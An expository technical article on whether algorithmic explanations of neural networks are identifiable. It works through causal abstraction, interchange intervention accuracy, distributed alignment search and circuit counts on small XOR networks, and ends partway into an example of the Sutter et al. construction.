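# Identifiability of Algorithmic Explanations of Neural Network Computation

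## What it means to say that a network implements an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains the behaviour of neural networks by describing the computation inside them, often as an algorithm. For example, a researcher might report that a vision network recognises rectangles by detecting edges, then right angles, and then checking that there are four right angles. An explanation of this kind is identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' standards for such explanations. If a quite different algorithm also meets them, the tests behind the report give no reason to believe one over the other.

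A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit computes a number, its activation, by taking a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below and applying a simple function to the result. Researchers can read and overwrite any of these numbers, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But nobody can follow an explanation that consists of millions of multiplications. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description in terms that people understand, and they need a criterion for when that description is true of the network. Much of the field takes its criterion from the theory of causal abstraction, which compares the effect of interfering with the network to the effect of interfering with the algorithm in the same way.

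### An algorithm and a network for one task

The hierarchical equality task comes from psychology, where researchers have used it to test abstract reasoning in young children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. One obvious procedure is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results.

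To state that procedure exactly, the theory uses a causal model: a set of variables, together with a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, its parents. In symbols, a causal model is a pair $(\mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F})$ with one function $\mathcal{F}_X$ for every $X$ in $\mathbf{V}$. An algorithm, in the sense that matters here, is a causal model that someone offers as a description of what a network does. Let the four objects be binary digits $x_1, \dots, x_4$, and let $[\,\cdot\,]$ equal 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The algorithm for the task is then

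$$E_1=[x_1=x_2],\qquad E_2=[x_3=x_4],\qquad C=[E_1=E_2].$$

The model is causal because it describes what happens under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable takes that value regardless of its parents' values. On the input (1,1,0,1), the algorithm gives $E_1=1$, $E_2=0$ and $C=0$. The hard intervention $E_2 \leftarrow 1$ changes $C$ to 1, although $x_3$ and $x_4$ are still unequal.

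Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, constructed by hand a small network that does the same task. It uses the function ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and 0 when it is not. The first hidden layer has four units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

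Write $d=h_1+h_2$ and $e=h_3+h_4$. On binary inputs $d$ is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it does not, and $e$ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer and the output are

$$k_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-e),\quad k_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(e-d),\quad k_3=d,\quad k_4=e,$$
$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(k_1+k_2-0.99\,k_3-0.99\,k_4).$$

An output of $y\le 0$ counts as "yes, the relations match". If neither pair differs, everything is 0. If both differ, the sum inside the last ReLU is $-1.98$ and $y$ is again 0. If exactly one pair differs, $y=1-0.99=0.01$ and the answer is "no". The last two weights must be negative, because with $+0.99$ two differing pairs would give $y=1.98$ and the wrong answer. The output formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of this network also has these minus signs.

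### Matching interventions

The network is itself a causal model, with thirteen variables, so asking whether it implements the algorithm means comparing two causal models at different levels of detail. The comparison first requires an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of units, with no unit in two groups, and a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. For $E_1$, the group is $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and the rule is "1 if $h_1=h_2$, otherwise 0". For $E_2$, the group is $\{h_3,h_4\}$ and the rule is the same. The output $y$ translates into $C=[y\le 0]$, and the units of the second hidden layer do not correspond to any variable of the algorithm.

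The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then carries it out on the algorithm. Let $N_i(x)$ be the activations of all units when network $N$ runs on input $x$ under intervention $i$, let $\tau$ translate activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. The condition is

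$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big)=A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. The last clause matters. No binary input produces $h_1=h_2=1$, and if someone forced the two units into that state, the rule for $E_1$ would read it as "equal" while the rest of the network responded as if the pair differed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the translation undefined for activations that no input produces.

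This restriction suggests a practical test, the interchange intervention, often called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations of the chosen group, then runs it on a base input, overwriting that group with the recorded values and letting the computation continue to the output. The researcher does the same in the algorithm, giving $E_1$ the value it has on the source, and compares the outputs. For example, with the base (0,0,1,1) and the source (1,0,0,0), $E_1$ becomes 0 in the algorithm, $E_2$ stays at 1, and $C=0$. In the network, $(h_1,h_2)=(1,0)$ comes from the source and $(h_3,h_4)=(0,0)$ from the base, so $d=1$, $e=0$ and $y=0.01$, which translates into $C=0$, the same output as the algorithm's.

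Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm agree. For a variable $V$ aligned with a group of units $\Pi_V$, and a finite set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^2}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{X}}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbf{1}\Big[A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=N_{\Pi_V\leftarrow\Pi_V(s)}(b)\Big],$$

where $b$ is the base, $s$ the source, $V(s)$ the value of the variable on the source and $\Pi_V(s)$ the activations of its units there. Both sides of the equation stand for final outputs, translated into the same terms. If one only ever used the base as its own source, IIA would reduce to ordinary accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the measure more generally, as an expectation over whatever distribution of interventions the researcher picks, so an IIA always belongs to a particular set of interventions.

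The equality network has 16 inputs, so there are 256 ordered pairs of base and source. Aligning $E_1$ with units 1 and 2 together gives an IIA of 1, because the intervention copies the full value of $d$ from the source, $e$ still comes from the base, and the rest of the network compares them correctly.

We now align $E_1$ with unit 1 alone. The intervention copies $h_1$ from the source, while $h_2$ keeps its value from the base. The source's second pair has no effect, and the base's second pair affects both outputs in the same way, so we only need to check each of the source's four possible first pairs against each of the base's four. Each of these 16 combinations represents 16 of the 256 cases.

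| First pair of the source | $h_1$ copied into the base run | $E_1$ in the algorithm | First pairs of the base for which the outputs agree | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | 3 of 4 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | 3 of 4 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | all | 4 of 4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | (0,1) | 1 of 4 |

That makes 11 successes out of 16, an IIA of 0.6875. The failures occur because unit 1 responds to only one of the two ways a pair can differ, and unit 2 responds to the other.

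Scores below 1 need careful interpretation. A unit with no influence on the output would still score one half here, because base and source have the same relation in their first pairs half of the time. An inaccurate description can also score close to 1. For example, a different algorithm for the task sets $P=1$ when only the first pair differs, $Q=1$ when only the second does, and $C=1$ when $P$ and $Q$ are both 0. Aligning $P$ with $k_1$ gives an IIA of 15/16. The outputs disagree only when both pairs of the base differ and the source has $P=1$. In that case the algorithm outputs $C=0$, but the terms $-0.99\,k_3$ and $-0.99\,k_4$ hold $y$ at 0, which translates into $C=1$.

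### Why researchers intervene

Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs would take far less work, but it cannot distinguish between different procedures that compute the same function. On binary inputs, the answer to the equality task is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so any pairing of the digits gives the right answer. An algorithm that compares $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$, and then compares the results, is therefore correct on all 16 inputs, but this network does not implement it. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both produce all zeros in the first hidden layer, and therefore identical activations in every later layer, although $x_1=x_3$ holds only for the first input. No group of hidden units can therefore encode whether $x_1=x_3$, and interchange interventions with these inputs as sources reveal the mismatch.

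An earlier paper, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced IIA as a percentage, makes the same point with a network for logical AND. The network is right on all four possible inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%, because six of the 32 interchange interventions on its two variables produce a different output from the algorithm's.

Another alternative is decoding, or probing, which involves training a small auxiliary model to predict some quantity from the activations and taking success as a sign that the network represents the quantity. But a successful decoder shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In the equality network, a decoder reading the first hidden layer could perfectly predict which of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is larger whenever they differ, since one case activates unit 1 and the other unit 2. The network does not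 use this information, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ affect the rest of the computation only through their sum, and replacing the activations (1,0) with (0,1) never changes the output. Another worry was that powerful decoders can themselves learn the relation between the activations and the quantity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recalls that interventions were expected to solve these problems, because if changing a representation changes the behaviour as predicted, the network must be using that representation.

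Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this with an older philosophical discussion of when an internal state represents something. On the account they adopt, the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. Decoding provides evidence only that the state carries the information. If we set $E_1$ to a value that conflicts with the actual input and the output shows the corresponding error, we also have evidence that the system uses the information and that the state can misrepresent.

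### Alignment maps and how to learn them

So far each variable has had its own units. Networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, seldom oblige: a single unit usually takes part in encoding several things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with another network for AND. Its two hidden units hold the input rotated by 20 degrees,

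$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it outputs "true" when $h_1+h_2>1.8$. This is right on every input. Align the algorithm's copy of $x_1$ with $h_1$, however, and take the base (0,1) and the source (1,1). The algorithm outputs "true". The network combines $h_1=0.60$ from the source with $h_2=0.94$ from the base, falls short of 1.8, and outputs "false". Rotating the pair $(h_1,h_2)$ back by 20 degrees before the swap, and forward again after it, removes every such failure, because the rotated coordinates are just $x_1$ and $x_2$. The original test failed because of the coordinates in which the researchers had looked.

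An alignment map is the general form of this device. It is an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses a layer's activations $h$ in new coordinates $z=\phi(h)$. Blocks of these coordinates, rather than groups of units, then correspond to the variables of the algorithm, and one block may be left over for activity that corresponds to none of them. An interchange intervention on variable $V$ takes that variable's block from the source and everything else from the base, and converts the result back into activations:

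$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(z_V(s),\,z_{\text{rest}}(b)\big).$$

In the equality network, the change of coordinates $\phi$ can be the identity. In general, Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some change of coordinates. They add that this statement is incomplete until one specifies which changes of coordinates are admissible.

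Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds the map by training. The researcher supplies the algorithm, picks a layer and fixes the size of each block. For many pairs of base and source, the algorithm provides the output that ought to follow the intervention. The network then runs on the base with the swapped block, and gradient descent adjusts $\phi$, while the network's own weights stay as they are, so as to make that output more probable. The loss is

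$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{(b,s)}\log p_N^{\phi}\big(A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big|\,b,s\big),$$

where $p_N^{\phi}$ is the probability that the network assigns to an output after the intervention. IIA on pairs that played no part in the training is the measure of success. In the original method $\phi$ is a rotation, $z=Qh$ with an orthogonal matrix $Q$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method for learnable invertible functions in general. Block sizes call for a search of their own. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each size and keeps the best, whereas *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) makes the boundaries between blocks learnable along with the rotation.

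When Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality instead of writing its weights by hand, DAS found a rotation under which the algorithm with $E_1$ and $E_2$ reached an IIA of 100%. IIA was also 100% on a language task, where the algorithm's variable recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the aligned block in the language task decomposed into separate representations of the two words, so it recorded the words, from which entailment could be computed later, rather than entailment itself. They found no such decomposition for equality. Because IIA was 100% in both cases, it could not distinguish them without the further analysis.

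### Identifiable and incompatible explanations

A statistical model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its parameters, that is, if $P_\theta=P_{\theta'}$ implies $\theta=\theta'$, where $P_\theta$ is the distribution of the data under parameter value $\theta$. Suppose a scale reports the combined weight of two parcels, with some random error. Enough readings will determine the total as precisely as one likes, but no number of readings will determine the weight of either parcel. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) stresses that a failure of this kind limits what the evidence can establish, and that more data of the same sort will not remove the limit. The failure does not affect prediction, since the next reading depends only on the total. An added assumption can help. For example, anyone who knows the weight of one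 parcel can work out the weight of the other.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the statistical idea of identifiability to explanations of networks. The explanation takes the place of the parameter, and criteria of validity, such as a perfect IIA, take the place of agreement with data. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only valid one under fixed criteria, not counting trivial variants such as those that differ only in which value of a variable is labelled 0 and which is labelled 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this a conceptual analogy for now, because nobody has yet formalized interpretability as a problem of statistical inference. The analogy still has some use for a reader who doubts that a network has one true algorithm, since one can ask whether different methods arrive at equivalent results. *Causality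 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) considers this the more tractable question.

Two different explanations of a network can often both be right. For example, one account of the equality network mentions $E_1$ and $E_2$, while a coarser one mentions only $E_1$ and treats the rest as a single step. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by defining two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different computations. Incompatible explanations either give different algorithms for the same behaviour or place one algorithm in different parts of the network.

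The same work sorts the field's methods into two strategies, each of which can fail to be identifiable in a different way. What-then-where methods, such as DAS, start from a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it, with IIA as the criterion. Researchers propose a few candidates by hand because there is no systematic way to choose them. Where-then-what methods start from the network and look for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that reproduces the behaviour without the rest. The criterion is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from that of the full network. The researcher then interprets the circuit by assigning each unit a meaning consistent with the meanings of the units feeding into it.

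In the equality network, the second route quickly leads to a choice among several circuits. On binary inputs, deleting $k_3$, $k_4$, or both leaves the output correct on all 16 inputs, so at least four circuits have zero error, counting the full network. (The two units matter for real-valued inputs, where two pairs can differ by unequal amounts.) The choice of circuit also affects the interpretation. The algorithm with $P$ and $Q$, which scored 15/16 in the full network, has an IIA of 1 in the circuit without $k_3$ and $k_4$. A defender of the original account can reply that $P$ and $Q$ are a later stage of the same computation, because both follow from $E_1$ and $E_2$. The two accounts are still different algorithms for the same behaviour under the definition of Méloux and colleagues, but how much that difference matters is open to dispute.

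Interventions reject the alignment of $E_1$ with unit 1 and the algorithm that pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$, which no comparison of outputs on binary inputs could have done. But a perfect IIA establishes only that one algorithm fits under one alignment. It doesn't show whether untested candidates would also fit. Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate in networks small enough to allow it and found many that passed. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm passes for any network that solves the task if the alignment map may be any invertible function. These results leave open whether interventions can ever pick out one algorithm and, if so, what further assumptions that requires.

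## Counting every explanation of a small network

For their exhaustive test, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on XOR, the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They point out that papers in the field refer to "the circuit" behind a behaviour and to "discovering" it. This wording assumes that only one circuit exists, and they knew of no paper that states the assumption.

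### The four searches

The networks have two inputs, two hidden layers of a few units each, and one output. Two of the searches follow the where-then-what strategy, which starts from the network. The first goes through the network's circuits and keeps those with zero circuit error, which here means that they give the same answer as the network for all four combinations of input values. The second tries to interpret each of these circuits as a diagram of logic gates. An interpretation assigns each unit a gate, such as AND or OR, and a boundary. Activations above the boundary count as 1 and those below it as 0. The interpretation is valid if, for every combination of input values, each unit's value matches the output of its gate when the gate is applied to the values of the units feeding into it. Neither search involves interventions.

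The other two searches follow the what-then-where strategy. They start with a list of logical formulas that compute XOR, then look for places in the network where the variables of each formula could be. Each formula is an algorithm with a variable for every intermediate step. A mapping from variables to units is perfect if its IIA is 1. Four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source for each variable. The counts include only minimal mappings, in which no variable is mapped to a unit it doesn't need.

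The paper gives results for two different XOR networks, one in the main text and another, with fuller listings, in an appendix.

| Search | What counts as valid | Main example | Appendix example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Same answer as the network on all four inputs | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of the circuits | Gates consistent with one another on all four inputs | 535.8 per circuit on average | 114,230 in total, about 1,936 per circuit |
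| Formulas | At least one perfect mapping | 2 | 4 of 56 |
| Mappings of the formulas | IIA of 1 | 159 | 12 |

In the main example, the first strategy therefore yields about 45,500 explanations, and the second yields 159 from only two candidate algorithms. Méloux and colleagues conclude that identifiability fails at every stage, since neither the place nor the algorithm is unique. Whether the counts support this conclusion depends on what they include, and the appendix listings are detailed enough to check.

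### One circuit with 24 interpretations

One of the sparsest circuits in the appendix example has two units in each hidden layer and 24 valid interpretations. Let $p$ and $q$ be the units of its first hidden layer, and $r$ and $s$ those of its second. In one interpretation, $p$ computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and $q$ computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Unit $r$ computes the implication $p\to q$, which is 0 only when $p=1$ and $q=0$. The output is the negation of $r$, so the whole circuit computes

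$$\neg\big(\neg(x_1\wedge x_2)\to\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\big).$$

A rival interpretation assigns the same gates to all four hidden units, including $s$, which computes "$p$ or $q$" in both. It differs only at the output, which is now 1 when $s$ is 1 and $r$ is 0:

$$\neg\Big(\big(\neg(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\big)\to\big(\neg(x_1\wedge x_2)\to\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\big)\Big).$$

These are different algorithms for the same behaviour. The output depends only on $r$ in the shorter formula, but on both $r$ and $s$ in the longer one.

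| Run | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | $s$ | Output if it is "not $r$" | Output if it is "$s$ and not $r$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base (1,1), with $r$ copied from (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both formulas compute XOR, so they agree on all four inputs. They disagree only when $r$ and $s$ are both 0. No input produces that combination, but an interchange intervention does, as the last row shows. The circuit will then output either 1 or 0, so one of the two interpretations must be wrong. Both are on the list only because the search checks consistency without using interventions.

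The same objection applies to much of the rest of the list. Unit $p$ is most active on (0,0), least active on (1,1) and in between on the two mixed inputs. If the boundary is at −0.003, only (1,1) falls below it and $p$ is a NAND; if it is at 0.321, only (0,0) lies above it and $p$ is a NOR. Unit $q$ has the same pattern of activity, so the list contains 12 interpretations with $p$ as NAND and $q$ as NOR, and 12 with the gates swapped. Someone free to use three-valued variables would probably say that both units track how many inputs are 1, and this doubling would disappear.

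In the second hidden layer, each unit again has two possible boundaries, and three of the four combinations work. The fourth fails because it gives $r$ and $s$ the same values on (0,0) as on (0,1), although the outputs differ. That makes six ways of reading the hidden units as 0s and 1s. The remaining factor of four comes from gates that differ only on combinations of values that no input produces. Some of these differences don't change the formula for the output. For example, $s$ computes "$p$ or $q$" in one interpretation and copies $p$ in another, but the output doesn't depend on $s$ in either.

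One interchange intervention, which copies only $p$ from the source (0,0) into the base (0,1), would cut the list in half. If $p$ is a NAND, its value stays 1 and the output should remain 1. If $p$ is a NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1, both first-layer units then have their values for (0,0), and the output should drop to 0. This intervention and the one in the table would together leave either eight or four of the 24 interpretations, depending on how the circuit responds. Further interventions might eliminate those as well. If the other 58 circuits are like this one, the total of 114,230 mainly reflects how weak the consistency criterion is.

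### The four formulas that passed

The what-then-where results are harder to dismiss, since those searches do use interventions. For the appendix example, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR with a depth of three, not counting reorderings such as $x_2\wedge x_1$ for $x_1\wedge x_2$. Four of them had valid mappings:

$$F_1=\neg(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_1\vee x_2)$$
$$F_2=\neg\big((x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\big)$$
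$$F_3=\neg\big((x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\big)\wedge(x_1\vee x_2)$$
$$F_4=\neg\Big(\big((x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\big)\vee\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\Big)$$

$F_1$ outputs 1 when its variables, NAND and OR, are both 1. $F_2$ outputs 1 when its variables, AND and NOR, are both 0. AND is NAND with its two values swapped, and NOR is OR with its two values swapped, so $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the same algorithm with its values labelled differently. Under the definition of identifiability, such trivial variants don't count as different. $F_3$ and $F_4$ are related in the same way. The four formulas therefore amount to two algorithms, and the 12 mappings to six.

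The two algorithms differ. In $F_1$, the network computes NAND and OR once each and combines them. In $F_3$, it first combines them into a variable that already equals XOR, then combines this variable with a second copy of OR in another unit. Let the three units of the first hidden layer be $a$, $b$ and $c$. All the mappings place AND or its negation in $b$. $F_1$ has one mapping with OR in $a$ and another in $c$, while $F_3$ needs both $a$ and $c$ for its two copies of OR (one with its values swapped).

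It is hard to see how both algorithms can have perfect IIA. Suppose the base is (0,0), the source is (0,1), and we copy only $c$. Under $F_1$ with OR in $c$, OR becomes 1 and NAND is already 1, so the output should be 1. Under $F_3$, only one of the two copies of OR becomes 1, so the output should be 0. The network can produce only one of these outputs, so at least one algorithm must fail on this pair under the definition of IIA in the paper's appendix. Either the search used a looser test or the list contains a mistake.

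The two placements of $F_1$ are also incompatible, but showing this takes a stronger test than IIA, which the paper defines as changing one variable at a time. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have their values from (0,0) and $c$ has its value from (0,1). If OR is in $c$, then OR and NAND are both 1 and the output should be 1. If OR is in $a$, this intervenes on both variables at once, setting OR to 0 and NAND to 1, and the output should be 0. Constructive abstraction covers such joint interventions, so at most one of the two placements can satisfy it.

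On a strict count, then, this network implements at most one of the two algorithms, and if that algorithm is $F_1$, it can be located in only one place in the network. That is far fewer than 12 mappings or 114,230 interpretations. The number of mappings in the main example, 159, may or may not fall as much. Anyone with the network could check quickly, because testing each mapping takes at most hundreds of interventions.

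### How many of the circuits are really different

A different weakness of the circuit counts is that circuits overlap. The search imposed no minimum sparsity, so it counted a circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection added as two. If six connections can be deleted in any combination without changing an answer, the network has $2^6=64$ perfect circuits, even if they all work in the same way. The counts in the appendix example (59) and the main example (85) are of this order.

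The small set of inputs also increases the total. A circuit has to get only four answers right, which random guessing would do one time in 16. A wider range of inputs would eliminate some circuits, as real-valued inputs do for three of the four perfect circuits in the equality network.

A follow-up study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, gives some reason to think that redundancy is a large part of the story. It reports experiments with small networks trained on Boolean tasks under varying conditions. When the task became simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, and yet the circuits became increasingly redundant. A high number of circuits is therefore compatible with a single mechanism. Training methods that encourage sparsity had only a weak correlation with uniqueness, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train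 the problem away. (Choosing the sparsest circuit after training is a separate proposal.)

Stricter tests can reduce the number of circuits, though perhaps not to one. The blog post *comparing across possible worlds* describes an attempt with another XOR network, which has two hidden layers of two units each. The method treats a circuit as a single component and exchanges activations between runs on different inputs, either inside the circuit or in the rest of the network. Several sets of units got perfect scores for whether the circuit's activations are sufficient for the output and whether they are necessary. Two further scores measure whether the units outside the circuit could restore the output by themselves and whether disturbing those units would spoil it. One set of units scored better than all the others on both of these.

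But several circuits share that set of units and differ only in the connections they keep, and they all scored the same. This is unsurprising, because exchanging activations overwrites units and leaves the connections alone. The differences matter for a claim about which unit passes information to which, though not for a claim about which units take part in the computation. The result also comes from one network and four inputs, so such a clear winner among the sets of units may not be typical.

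So the conclusion of Méloux and colleagues is better supported as a claim about criteria than as a claim about networks. Zero circuit error and consistent gates are not enough to identify a unique circuit or a unique algorithm, respectively. These failures matter because researchers who study larger networks often have no stronger evidence than a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and a plausible interpretation of its parts. But the counts don't establish that a small XOR network implements thousands of algorithms in any sense that would hold under the full set of interventions. Méloux and colleagues propose stricter criteria drawn from causal abstraction, and also suggest that uniqueness may be unnecessary for some purposes.

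### Larger networks and different training

Méloux and colleagues argue, with support from several experiments, that the problem persists when the network grows or the training changes. This is their reply to the objection that such small networks are unrepresentative, since a network with more to do or better training might allow fewer alternative explanations.

The results are clearest for hidden-layer width. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to 910,000 in the widest, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Under 2% of the networks had a single valid mapping. The follow-up study also found significantly more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers.

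Some of this growth occurs because larger networks have more candidates. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of width $k$ and one output has $k^2+3k$ connections, so it has $2^{k^2+3k}$ subsets of connections. That is 1,024 for width 2 and 262,144 for width 3. Additional units also create more opportunities for redundancy. Still, if the objection were right, the number of explanations should have fallen as networks grew, so the trend counts against it. The large totals for interpretations depend on the consistency criterion, which is weak, so the mappings are better evidence here, even if some of them are relabelled duplicates.

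Multiple explanations also persisted under three changes to training. The researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, which might have forced the units into more definite roles. They varied the loss cutoff, the level of error at which training stops, to see whether longer training would lead the network to one solution, and they varied the amount of noise. In another experiment, they replaced XOR with AND, OR or implication as the target.

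They also trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. An exhaustive search of the whole network would have been impractical, so they searched only its final layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. This partly answers the complaint about tiny input sets, since reproducing the network's answers on thousands of images is a much harder test than reproducing them on four binary inputs. But it doesn't address overlap between circuits, since twelve connections that one could delete in any combination would give 4,096 circuits, more than the search found.

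These networks are all far smaller than a language model, and exhaustive search cannot scale to that size because the number of candidates grows too quickly. Evidence about large pretrained networks has to come from methods that find some of the valid circuits without listing them all. Overlap between circuits need not explain why a large network has many valid ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits in language models that perform a task well but share little structure.

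## Why an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues looked for each variable in the units themselves of the XOR networks. Sutter and colleagues consider a much wider search, in which the alignment map may be any invertible function. They prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network that solves the task.

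### The kind of abstraction in the theorem

A distributed abstraction has one alignment map per layer. For a layer with $d$ units, the map $\phi$ can be any one-to-one correspondence between $\mathbb{R}^d$ and itself, even a nonlinear or discontinuous one. The researcher can also choose the rule that translates each variable's block into a value. The map doesn't apply to the network's inputs, and the network's answer is always the one with the highest probability, so the researcher can't produce a match by relabelling questions or answers.

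An input-restricted intervention may only set a block to a value that the block takes when the network runs on some input, possibly with other input-restricted interventions earlier in the network. All interchange interventions meet this condition, including those that change several variables at once. Agreement under all input-restricted interventions is a weaker requirement than agreement under every conceivable intervention, but Sutter and colleagues note that practitioners typically use it. Such agreement also implies an IIA of 1 on every set of interchange interventions.

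### The five assumptions

Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the state of layer $\ell$ on input $x$, meaning the activations of all its units. Let $g_\ell(h)_y$ be the probability the network assigns to output $y$ when layer $\ell$ is in state $h$, and let $T(x)$ be the correct answer for $x$. The assumptions are as follows.

1. Countable inputs. One can list the inputs as $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}, \dots$, even if the list never ends.
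2. Injectivity. No two inputs share a hidden state in any layer: $x\neq x'$ implies $h_\ell(x)\neq h_\ell(x')$.
3. Reachable outputs. For every layer $\ell$ and output $y$, there is a state $h$ with $g_\ell(h)_y>g_\ell(h)_{y'}$ for all $y'\neq y$. The state need not be one that any input produces.
4. Matching order. Each variable $V$ of the algorithm can have its own unit $u(V)$, such that if $V$ comes before $W$ in the algorithm, $u(V)$ comes before $u(W)$ in the network. Every hidden layer also has at least one unit to spare.
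5. Correctness. The network solves the task: its most probable output on $x$ is $T(x)$ for every $x$.

Text satisfies the first assumption, because there are only finitely many strings of each length. So do digital images of a fixed size. Real-valued inputs don't, although a computer can only represent finitely many of them.

### The proof

We start with a single hidden layer. By injectivity, each input has its own hidden state, so we can number the states $h^{(1)}, h^{(2)},\dots$ in the same order as the inputs. The map writes the number of the state into every coordinate:

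$$\phi\big(h^{(n)}\big)=(n,n,\dots,n).$$

Any single coordinate now identifies the input. The rule for a variable $V$ reads the number in $V$'s coordinate, looks up the input with that number and returns $V$'s value on that input. So every variable of every algorithm can be matched to a coordinate in the layer, whether or not the network computes anything like that algorithm.

Suppose we copy $V$ from source number $n$ into base number $m$. The resulting code has $n$ in $V$'s coordinate and $m$ everywhere else. If $n\neq m$, this code belongs to no input, and we haven't yet decided which activations it stands for. The code specifies the new value of $V$ and, through the spare coordinate, the base input. The algorithm computes some output $y^*$ from these, and the network should output the same. By the third assumption, some hidden state makes the network output $y^*$. The rest of the network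 is continuous, so every state in a small ball around that one also produces $y^*$. The ball contains uncountably many states, and inputs and interventions together have used only countably many, so we pick an unused one and let $\phi^{-1}$ send the code there.

Once we have done this for every code that an intervention can produce, the network agrees with the algorithm after every intervention. They also agree without intervention, because the network solves the task. To extend the map to the rest of the space, we can use any one-to-one pairing of the remaining states with the remaining codes. Such a pairing exists because both sets have the same cardinality as $\mathbb{R}^d$.

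For deeper networks, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer. Some of the states that reach a layer come from earlier interventions, but there are only countably many states in total, so numbering them still works. The spare coordinate preserves the values of all earlier variables so that later variables can depend on them.

This induction needs slightly more than the second assumption. States produced by interventions must also remain distinct in later layers, which distinctness on inputs doesn't guarantee. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the components of a transformer are not injective on arbitrary vectors. We can repair the proof by choosing the states more carefully. If we move continuously from a state that leads to $y^*$ to one that leads to another output, the last hidden layer also changes continuously and passes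 through uncountably many values that still lead to $y^*$. We can therefore always pick a state that produces a value there that no state used so far has produced. States that produce different values in the last hidden layer must also differ in every layer on the way.

The construction uses almost nothing about how the network works. To build $\phi^{-1}$, one must know in advance what the algorithm would output for each combination of base and source, then select activations that make the network output it. Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every computation relies on a similar freedom to choose the mapping.

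### A network for XOR

A small example shows the construction in full. Let a network compute XOR from two hidden units,

$$u=x_1-x_2,\qquad v=x_1+x_2,$$

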